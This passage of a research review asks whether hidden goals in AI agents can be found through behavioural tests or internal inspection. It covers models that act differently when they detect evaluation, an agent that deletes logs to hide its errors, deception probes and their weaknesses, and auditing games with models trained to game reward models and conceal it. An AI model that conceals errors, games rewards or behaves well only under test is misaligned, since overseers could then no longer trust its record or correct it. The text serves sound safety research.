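People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply these. Davidson's principle of charity, which takes speakers to be mostly right, is one such assumption. Courts make a similar one when they infer that a person who loaded and aimed a gun wanted to hit something. A supporter of external measurement can therefore accept the theorem and reply that people have always relied on such assumptions to interpret one another.

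That is a good answer for the perverse agent. If an agent completes nearly every task it receives, few people would suppose that it is trying to fail and not managing to. The answer is less convincing for the subtler question of which odd actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An observer who did not know about this bias would misread their preferences. People have had only a few years to learn about the mistakes of language models, compared with thousands for those of humans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning unlikely to hold for such agents, and uses probes to look for goals in the activations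 instead.

If all four descriptions predict the same behaviour, a company that only wants to predict this agent may not need to know which is true. But the company will probably retrain the agent, and the differences could then affect its behaviour. If training corrected an agent's mistakes without changing what it wanted, an agent that wanted to hide its errors would hide them more skilfully, while one that wanted them seen would start to protect the logs.

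### Models that differ only outside the test

A more dangerous ambiguity concerns agents that behave alike in tests and differently afterwards. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training and encourage very different behaviour when circumstances change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, gives a formal version for models that respond to signs of being tested. It makes three assumptions:

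- Evaluators observe the model in a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on information that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the format of a prompt.
- Among the models that might be in front of the evaluators, at least two respond identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test built from those interactions can distinguish the two models. If both have the same probability of giving each response at each step, then each possible record of the test is as probable under one model as under the other. No record is therefore evidence for either model over the other, and repeating the tests does not change this.

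The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so how worrying the theorem is depends on how plausible that assumption is. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result, or claim that testing is useless or that a model which passes is probably deceptive. A good score is still valid evidence about behaviour under the conditions of the test, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence about behaviour everywhere. Davidson's fully informed interpreter would not have this problem, because the interpreter would already know what the agent does when nobody is testing it.

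Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other takes a safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
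|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Removing the guardrails during a test would have exposed the second agent at once, but it is hard for an investigator to know which cue to remove.

To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer with one label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they said it was deployed. When the instructions used the same wording as in training, the model chose the right label every time on prompts it had not seen. When they were reworded, it was right in 15.9% of cases and gave no valid label in about two-thirds. It gave the deployment label for only one of the 1,440 prompts that described deployment in new words. The model had evidently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise a test.

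The paper also contains a more encouraging result. Let V be the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the amount of information that the model's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in. If tests and deployment are equally likely, then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the model cannot tell tests from deployment, I is zero and it has to behave the same way in both. A weak clue allows only a small difference. If the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms) and V can be as high as 0.10. An agent that deleted logs only when the signal pointed to deployment would do so in 55% of deployment sessions but also in 45% of tests, which would expose it. To delete logs in deployment but never in tests, it would need a signal that never appears in the tests.

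### What a clean record proves

A clean test record can only put an upper limit on how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose a company tests an agent 10,000 times and finds no concealment. If the agent's true rate of concealment were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, an agent that took 10 million actions would conceal something about 3,000 times. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million, the company would need about 30 million clean tests.

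Even this modest guarantee holds only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the agent treats all variations of a scenario alike, the company effectively has 100 tests and a limit of about 3%.

The tests must also resemble deployment in every respect that the agent responds to, or the calculated limit will apply only to the test conditions. The shortcut-taking agent in Santos-Grueiro's grid failed about 8 times in 100,000 tests. The usual statistics would put its failure rate below about 0.014% with 95% confidence, but its rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times higher.

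Suppose the company repeats the audit-log experiment with an agent that conceals its errors only when it thinks nobody is testing it. The agent deletes no logs, either in the 100 runs where the log records its error or in the 100 where it does not. An honest agent that leaves all logs alone would produce the same result. If the concealing agent is certain to recognise the experiment, this result is equally probable for both agents, and the company should be exactly as suspicious as before.

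The company's experiment can work even if the agent usually recognises it. Suppose the agent fails to recognise the experiment in one run out of ten, and then deletes an incriminating log 30% of the time. It will delete the log in 3% of the relevant runs, so its chance of completing all 100 without a deletion is only about 5%. But repetition helps only if recognition varies from run to run. It won't help if something about the restored server reveals the experiment to the agent in all 100 runs.

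External measurement is much better at revealing concealment than at ruling it out. An agent that wants to look honest has no obvious reason to delete incriminating logs during a test, so the earlier contrast of 30 deletions against 4 would still be good evidence even if the agent had known about the experiment.

### Whether simplicity or training can narrow the candidates

Supporters of external measurement can object that the theorem treats every conceivable model as a serious candidate. Endless theories fit any finite set of observations, but scientists still learn by ignoring the contrived ones. An agent that conceals errors only outside tests needs a way to recognise tests and a rule for when to switch behaviour, whereas an honest agent needs neither. On this view, training should usually produce the honest agent because it is simpler.

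The objection is reasonable, and simplicity helps more here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle, because honest agents and selective concealers do behave differently. How much it helps depends on how much more complex concealment is than honesty. One common method halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every additional bit in its description. Selective concealment would then start out about a million times less likely than honesty if it took 20 more bits to describe, but only 32 times less likely if it took 5 more. Clean test results cannot change this ratio if both agents would have passed every test, so the company's final judgement would depend on the difference in description length, which nobody knows how to measure.

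The number could be small. A capable model may already have learned to recognise tests for other purposes, so a rule that uses this ability would add little. The world-model theorem gives some support for this. If being watched changes what an action leads to, an agent that achieves a wide range of goals has to know something about when it is being watched. This argument applies the theorem well beyond its formal conditions, but it suggests that selective concealment adds less to a more capable model.

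Santos-Grueiro answers the objection with the Llama experiment. About 1,500 examples and ordinary methods were enough to train a model to switch its behaviour, so standard training does not reliably exclude such models. This refutes the claim that training could never produce one. It is little evidence of how often training does so by accident, because these examples rewarded the switch directly. The model's errors on reworded instructions also fit the view that a robust switch is harder to learn than a crude one.

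The details of an agent's training can be more informative than general appeals to simplicity. If the company had graded the agent only on its closing reports, training would have favoured agents that kept their errors out of those reports, so concealment would be a serious possibility. If graders had instead inspected the logs and penalised every deletion, concealment that graders could detect would be less likely. But an agent that hid its errors only when nobody could check would have earned the same grades as an honest one, so even a full account of the grading would not show which of the two the company had built.

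Someone who rules out selective concealment using records of how a developer trained a model, or assumptions about which models are simple, also concedes part of the dispute. Neither the records nor the assumptions are part of the model's execution footprint, so the conclusion no longer rests on external measurement alone.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* recommends that investigators report the whole range of objectives that fit their observations, rather than a single most likely one, and estimate how much harm the model might do under each. After the 30-against-4 result, the range would include concealment and a habit of treating error messages as rubbish, and the company could design its next experiment to tell them apart. After 0 against 0, the range would include honesty and selective concealment, and the company would have to plan for both or find another source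 of evidence. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding the model's internal states to the record, since two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, but does not claim that current tools can read those states well enough to give a guarantee.

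## Whether internal inspection can single out one explanation

Researchers who look inside a model have to work out what its numbers mean, and experiments on small networks show that many incompatible interpretations can pass the usual checks. To test whether a probe detects deception, researchers also need examples they already know are deceptive, which they usually choose by looking at behaviour or by telling a model to lie.

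### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Apart from a little added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so its whole behaviour is easy to learn, but how it gets the answer is less obvious. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and give 1 if either is true.

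The researchers first looked for circuits by removing neurons and connections in every possible combination and keeping each remaining part that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by giving every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

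One set of numbers can be read in several ways. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if a researcher counts any value above 0 as "yes", and AND if only 2 counts. The rest of the circuit rules out some combinations of readings, but in these networks hundreds remained.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for its intermediate steps. They tested each match causally, by patching the activations that supposedly held a step and checking that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They tried two of the many algorithms that compute XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways.

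Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Large models are trained on many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity and therefore fewer interpretations. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

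These counts probably overstate the ambiguity. A network may do the same calculation in two places, so that two explanations are both right. A part that works alone may also not be the part the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would require researchers to show that whatever an explanation leaves out has no effect. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because very different explanations may differ in size by a single neuron.

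They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and an engineer can use either. For questions of intent, whether uniqueness matters depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. Suppose one explanation of the deleted audit log includes the step "is this error mine?" and another includes only "does this file contain the word 'error'?" They disagree about whether the agent was hiding anything, which matters a great deal more than whether the step happens in layer 20 or layer 30, a detail that hardly matters for judging intent.

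### When the mapping does the work

The causal test needs a mapping, which is a rule for translating the network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that almost any algorithm will pass the test if there is no limit on how complicated this rule can be.

In the version of the test they studied, a researcher takes the activations h from one layer and passes them through a reversible function φ. This gives an equally long list of new numbers, z = φ(h). Some of these, z₁, are supposed to hold one step of the algorithm, and z₂ holds the rest. The researcher runs the network on inputs A and B, combines z₁ from B with z₂ from A, and converts the result back into activations:

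h_new = φ⁻¹( z₁ from input B, z₂ from input A )

The network then finishes its calculation from h_new. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would if the same swap were made in the algorithm. The researcher trains φ to maximise this score.

One of the tasks resembles the sentence about John giving Mary a bottle of milk. The algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to choose the name that completes the sentence. Replacing the order with the one from a sentence of the other type should therefore make the network choose the other name.

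The theorem covers any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, under fairly mild conditions. The two most important are that every input produces different activations at each layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. The first condition means that φ can, in effect, identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's answer. The second means that φ can then map this answer to activations that make the network produce it. The algorithm therefore passes the test because φ is carrying it out.

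Researchers can also find such mappings in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible enough φ, they could fit the name-order algorithm even to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. They also got perfect scores from untrained models with random weights. An untrained model has not learned to do anything with names, so a perfect score cannot by itself show that a model uses the algorithm.

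### Restrictions that make the test informative

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. A linear mapping can do little more than rotate the activations, so it is much less able to carry out an algorithm of its own. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as they should in a good test. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may perform part of the computation themselves. There is also growing evidence that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear search would miss.

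Researchers can try increasingly complex mappings between a model's internal states and a proposed algorithm, and report how complex the mapping must be before the algorithm fits. As training went on, simpler mappings became sufficient. An untrained copy of the model is a useful control. If the algorithm fits that copy just as easily, the fit is not evidence of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and an older debate about probes did not settle that question either.

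The mapping should also work on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the score was low. A mapping that had captured how the model handles word order should work regardless of the names.

The company with the deleted log could combine these restrictions by finding a linear pattern for "this error is mine" in sessions involving logs, then testing it, unchanged, on sessions in which the agent's mistakes appear in emails or test results. The result would still depend on an assumption about how the model stores information, much as inferring goals from behaviour depends on an assumption about how an agent reasons. But the company can check the assumption about storage against new cases.

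### What would count as a belief

An agent cannot cover up an error unless it believes there is one, so a company might start by looking for that belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal state a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy. What researchers read from the model's internal state should mostly be true on subjects where the model should have accurate information, which resembles Davidson's principle of charity. The second is coherence, so researchers who find the belief that a log records an error should not also find the belief that it doesn't when they use the same method. The third is uniformity, which means that the same way of reading the state should work for logs, cities and numbers. The fourth is use, which means that the model has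 to draw on the state to produce its output.

No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that could tell true from false sentences about a set of common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in simple sentences. Other properties could also coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

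Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to look inside models partly because, in 2024, they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. They wrote that language models do no long-term planning and mostly just produce text. Agents that run commands for hours now provide far more behaviour to study. The four requirements are still useful, but a cover-up also involves a goal. Accuracy can't help identify a goal, because a goal isn't true or false.

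### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Most deception probes begin with a model told to lie. In the best-known example, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed simple factual statements after instructions to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the five tokens before the cut. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its readings over the whole reply. They set the threshold for flagging a reply so that about 1% of ordinary, harmless replies would exceed it.

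Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the published code had calculated the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from the original 96%.

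More fundamentally, the examples may not have been deception at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Likewise, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues suggest testing for intent by changing what the target believes. For example, a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, or because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the first explanation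 becomes more likely. So before researchers can label an example to train a probe, they may have to run the kind of behavioural experiment the probe was meant to replace.

Other examples of apparent deception may be fiction. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if it were writing a story. A novelist writes false sentences without deceiving anyone. A probe that correctly detected deception might therefore not flag this response, and the test would count that as a miss.

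An instruction can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it insisted on this so firmly that they thought it had probably come to believe it. If so, it was answering honestly when it gave the wrong identity.

They consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could use only cases in which the model's written reasoning explicitly describes the deception. These labels are fairly reliable, but a probe that does well on them may detect only deception that overseers could have found by reading the reasoning. Researchers could also aim to detect any statement that contradicts the model's beliefs, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what those beliefs are.

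An agent's deceptions may also share no internal sign that a probe could find. A chess program can repeatedly play the same kind of attack because each search happens to favour it, without any component that represents that attack. An agent might likewise deceive repeatedly without any component that represents deception.

### Whether probes work in new settings

Cooney and colleagues tried to improve the labels by training 13 models to hide something and checking that they knew what they were hiding. One model assumes its user is a woman. When she asks it to translate a sentence about herself into French, it uses feminine endings and explains why in its written reasoning. But if she asks whether it knows her gender, it says no.

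The researchers then compared how well detectors caught lies in models told to lie and in models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies. Guessing would score 0.50 on this measure.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
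| Probe applied after asking the model "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe did no better than chance even when the researchers simply told a model to keep the user's gender secret, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie. The second scored 0.85 in that case, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to catch. Both probes still gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, so much of the problem was that a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer suited these models.

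A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. This result favours external measurement, but that detector had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the written reasoning revealed what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect the lie. They conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. More encouragingly, across 31 models that had been told to lie, every detector tended to work better on more capable models.

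Other tests in 2026 found similar problems. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe that is nearly perfect in the setting it was trained on can do worse than chance in another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattering lies and in tests that separated what was true from what the user expected. Training one probe on every kind of example largely fixed these failures, at least for those kinds.

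Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They think this is because pairs of honest and dishonest instructions capture deceptive intent instead of particular subject matter. But a probe might also respond to the form of the instructions. In *Rift* (2026), every request to lie used the same template, beginning "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest requests were short, direct questions. As the paper points out, a probe trained on lies about geography might then detect lies about science just by recognising the template.

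*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts. All eight probes were linear and differed mainly in their training examples. One, trained on bare factual statements, could perform poorly when the statements appeared in a conversation.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a probe made for each. This is reasonable for known threats but helps less when a company does not know what its agent might be hiding.

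### A comparison with behavioural predictors

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues that people hold AI to a standard they do not apply elsewhere. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, and employers trust people with dangerous jobs without scanning their brains. The paper proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, which would judge any method by the accuracy of its predictions in four increasingly difficult settings, the last of which tests whether the method works on a different model.

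A pilot with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, compared a linear probe with features of the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The probe scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance, and the behavioural features scored 0.104. But in the most common version of the score, always predicting 50% gives 0.25. If the pilot used that version, the probe did worse than always predicting 50%, which means it was often confident and wrong.

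The gap is large, but the pilot covered one model with about 2 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. It compared behavioural features with only one interpretability method, a simple kind of probe, and didn't test for deception or hidden goals. The result is consistent with other evidence that probes can fail on unfamiliar data, but it provides little evidence about which approach is better for finding out why an agent deleted a log.

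### Rare events and false alarms

Even a probe that kept its accuracy in new settings would raise mostly false alarms if concealment were rare. Suppose an agent takes 1 million actions, 10 of which are concealments. A probe that catches 90% of concealments and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions would flag about 9 concealments and 10,000 innocent actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
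| 10 concealments | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 innocent actions | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Only 9 of roughly 10,000 alarms, or about 0.09%, are real. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the probe would have to flag no more than about 9 innocent actions in a million.

The probe is still useful as a filter. It reduces the number of actions to examine by a factor of about 100 and misses only one of the ten concealments. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, which a small team could investigate. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that reads commands or written reasoning, so the rarity of concealment is no reason to prefer either approach.

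This makes the error rates very important, and they are hard to know. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold using ordinary chat replies. An agent working on a server routinely reads about errors, deletions and passwords, and if this raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the company would have 30,000 false alarms to deal with. To measure the 90% figure, the company would need a collection of real concealments, and Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone has one.

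### What interventions add

Supporters of internal inspection can reply that most of these failures concern probes, which only detect patterns, whereas patching and other interventions test causes. If a probe has only learned to recognise a template, removing the pattern it detects may not change whether the model lies. If removing the pattern makes lies much rarer and leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, the pattern plays some part in producing the lies, whatever labels the researchers used to find it.

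Language models are unusually good subjects for such experiments. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, researchers can reset a model's memory completely and make precise changes to its activations, so they can run the same session twice with a single internal difference. An external experiment can't do this because it has to change something the model reads, and that change may affect many internal states.

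Interventions could also help with the 10,000 alarms. The company could replay each flagged session up to the suspicious command, then compare the probability the model gives to the command with and without the pattern that set off the probe. If the probability hardly changes, the probe was probably responding to something that didn't matter to the decision. The remaining sessions would be worth examining more closely.

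But more than one explanation can pass an intervention test. Both XOR algorithms passed a causal test, and so did the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models. An intervention can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and so switch on a dormant part of the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem, in which defenders of one method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to stop an agent from deleting logs, but not for an investigator who wants to know why the agent deleted one last week, because the dormant part had no role in that decision.

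Interventions are often more useful for ruling explanations out. Suppose the company patches out the information that the error was the agent's own, and the agent still deletes the log in 30% of runs. Unless the edit missed a second copy of that information, the agent was not deleting the log to hide its own mistake.

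## What happened when both approaches hunted the same hidden objective

Researchers can compare external measurement with internal inspection by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking investigators to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can count how often each method succeeds. In these experiments, called auditing games, skilful questioning has usually worked at least as well as internal inspection. Internal tools have helped most when the model's own words were missing or misleading.

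### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are systems that score an AI's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version of the same model, describe how it was trained. The model first learned from text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

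To win, investigators had to discover that dozens of unrelated habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, served one purpose, which makes the game a reasonable test for questions of intent. The five preferences left out of the second stage suggest how an external test might work. If the model acted on those five as well, that would suggest it was pursuing high scores rather than just repeating the 47 habits it had learned. But to run this test, an investigator would already need to suspect the objective and know the list of preferences.

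Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its makers had done. The three that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find the objective. This doesn't prove that examining the model's internals made the difference, because the successful teams also had the documents about the invented study.

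Later experiments suggest that the documents mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the game in place of people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search for documents that revealed the objective. Training records fall outside both approaches, so a win that depended on them can't be credited entirely to either.

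Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether agents could find the objective without the data. They gave some agents a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text and was trained only on generic material. According to Anthropic, agents with this tool found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then found that the translated activations described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

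This is the clearest success for internal inspection, although at least 85% of attempts failed. The researchers also knew from earlier work roughly which layer to read. When they trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its translations referred to particular biases but not to reward models. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave too little. The translations helped agents connect the odd habits to a motive, but did not help them find significantly more of those habits. When agents could search the first-stage training data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well by itself and the translations added nothing.

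### Comparisons across many models

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained six models to use a secret but deny knowing it. Three gave hints about a secret word, two answered as if they knew the user's gender, and one followed coded instructions. The best external methods relied on prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of a message, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. These methods revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Internal tools helped less, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words. Almost no method worked when investigators asked directly for the secret word.

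In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models. Some models flattered users, for example, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator with ten guesses at each behaviour succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best of the 13 set-ups raised this to 58.0%. In that set-up, a second AI wrote many different passages for the model to continue as plain text rather than as a chat. Internal tools raised success by about 7 percentage points on average for the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points for the hardest.

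In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled whether models explained themselves honestly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on up to four of ten listed details. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to explain it falsely, and a third to give no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and predicted others. When explanations were truthful, an investigator who read them was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for one who used the best tool for examining the model's internals. When explanations were false, an investigator who read them did worse (73.1%) than one who ignored them (75.0%) or one who used the internal tool (78.7%).

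In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models. An AI investigator audited 163 of these models, and a second AI scored its description of each bias from 1 to 5. All three internal tools raised the scores for racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the score for age bias by 0.21.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that other people had trained to conceal information. These models often refuse to discuss politically sensitive events, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate and used less compute.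 Several methods, including plain-text completion, made the models more truthful, but none removed every false answer.

| Experiment | Models | External methods | Internal tools | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | The team limited to queries failed | All three teams with weights and training data succeeded | Internal tools and training data together |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, without training data | 1 | Under 3% | 12–15% with activations translated into text, under 3% with other tools | Internal |
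| Cywiński and colleagues | 6 | Over 90% for two of three kinds of secret | Better than reading replies alone, but below prefilling | External |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | From 7 points above chat to 4 below, depending on the models' training | External |
| Zhong and colleagues, truthful explanations | 240 | 81.8% of predictions correct | 79.4% | External, slightly |
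| Zhong and colleagues, false explanations | 240 | 75.0% | 78.7% | Internal |
| Wang and colleagues | 163 | Good when the written reasoning mentioned the bias | Helped for race, mixed for other biases | Depended on the bias |
| Casademunt and colleagues, detecting falsehoods | 2 | Close to an uncensored model | Similar | About equal |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable. Guessing a user's gender means choosing between two answers, but an agent investigating the reward-model objective had to work out an unusual motive with almost no hints.

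### When internal tools add something

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Suppose an investigator has seen a set of a model's decisions, D, and its explanation, V, and wants to predict its decision Y in a new case X. Let W be the output of an internal tool, and let Acc be the highest accuracy that any investigator could reach with the evidence in brackets. Then

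0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here I is the information W gives about Y beyond what the investigator already has from D, V and X. If a model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the predictions. The tool can add more when the explanation is false or missing, or when the investigator has seen fewer decisions. Without a truthful explanation, the best internal tool in *Pando* raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points with three examples and by 4 or 5 points with ten.

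External methods did well largely because many models revealed what they were hiding in some form of text. Among the medical models, Wang and colleagues found that the more often a model's written reasoning openly used the planted bias, the better the investigator tended to do without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). External methods are less reliable when a model reveals nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which external access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

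Internal tools have a similar weakness, because a model may not be using its secret when researchers read its activations. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this is why internal tools did poorly with direct questions. A model can refuse to reveal a secret word without first retrieving it. This is another reason for the company with the deleted audit log to read the activations from just before the deletion rather than those from a later interview.

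The choice of internal tool also matters. In *Pando*, the most useful was relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input affected the decision. In one analysis, whether a detail belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which detail was being scored, whether or not the model used it. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help either.

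### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

The left side of the inequality implies that more evidence can never harm an ideal investigator, who can always ignore it, but real investigators do worse with some tools than without them. In *AuditBench*, giving the AI investigator a version of the model steered towards honesty cut its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

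Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and found two further causes. First, investigators neglected useful tools, and never used basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, they failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators had the same problem with external evidence. Transcripts showed another model growing steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but investigators mistook this for flattery.

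Access to more data can also make an investigator less successful. In the reward-model game, agents that could search only the first-stage training data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and mostly searched the data from those stages.

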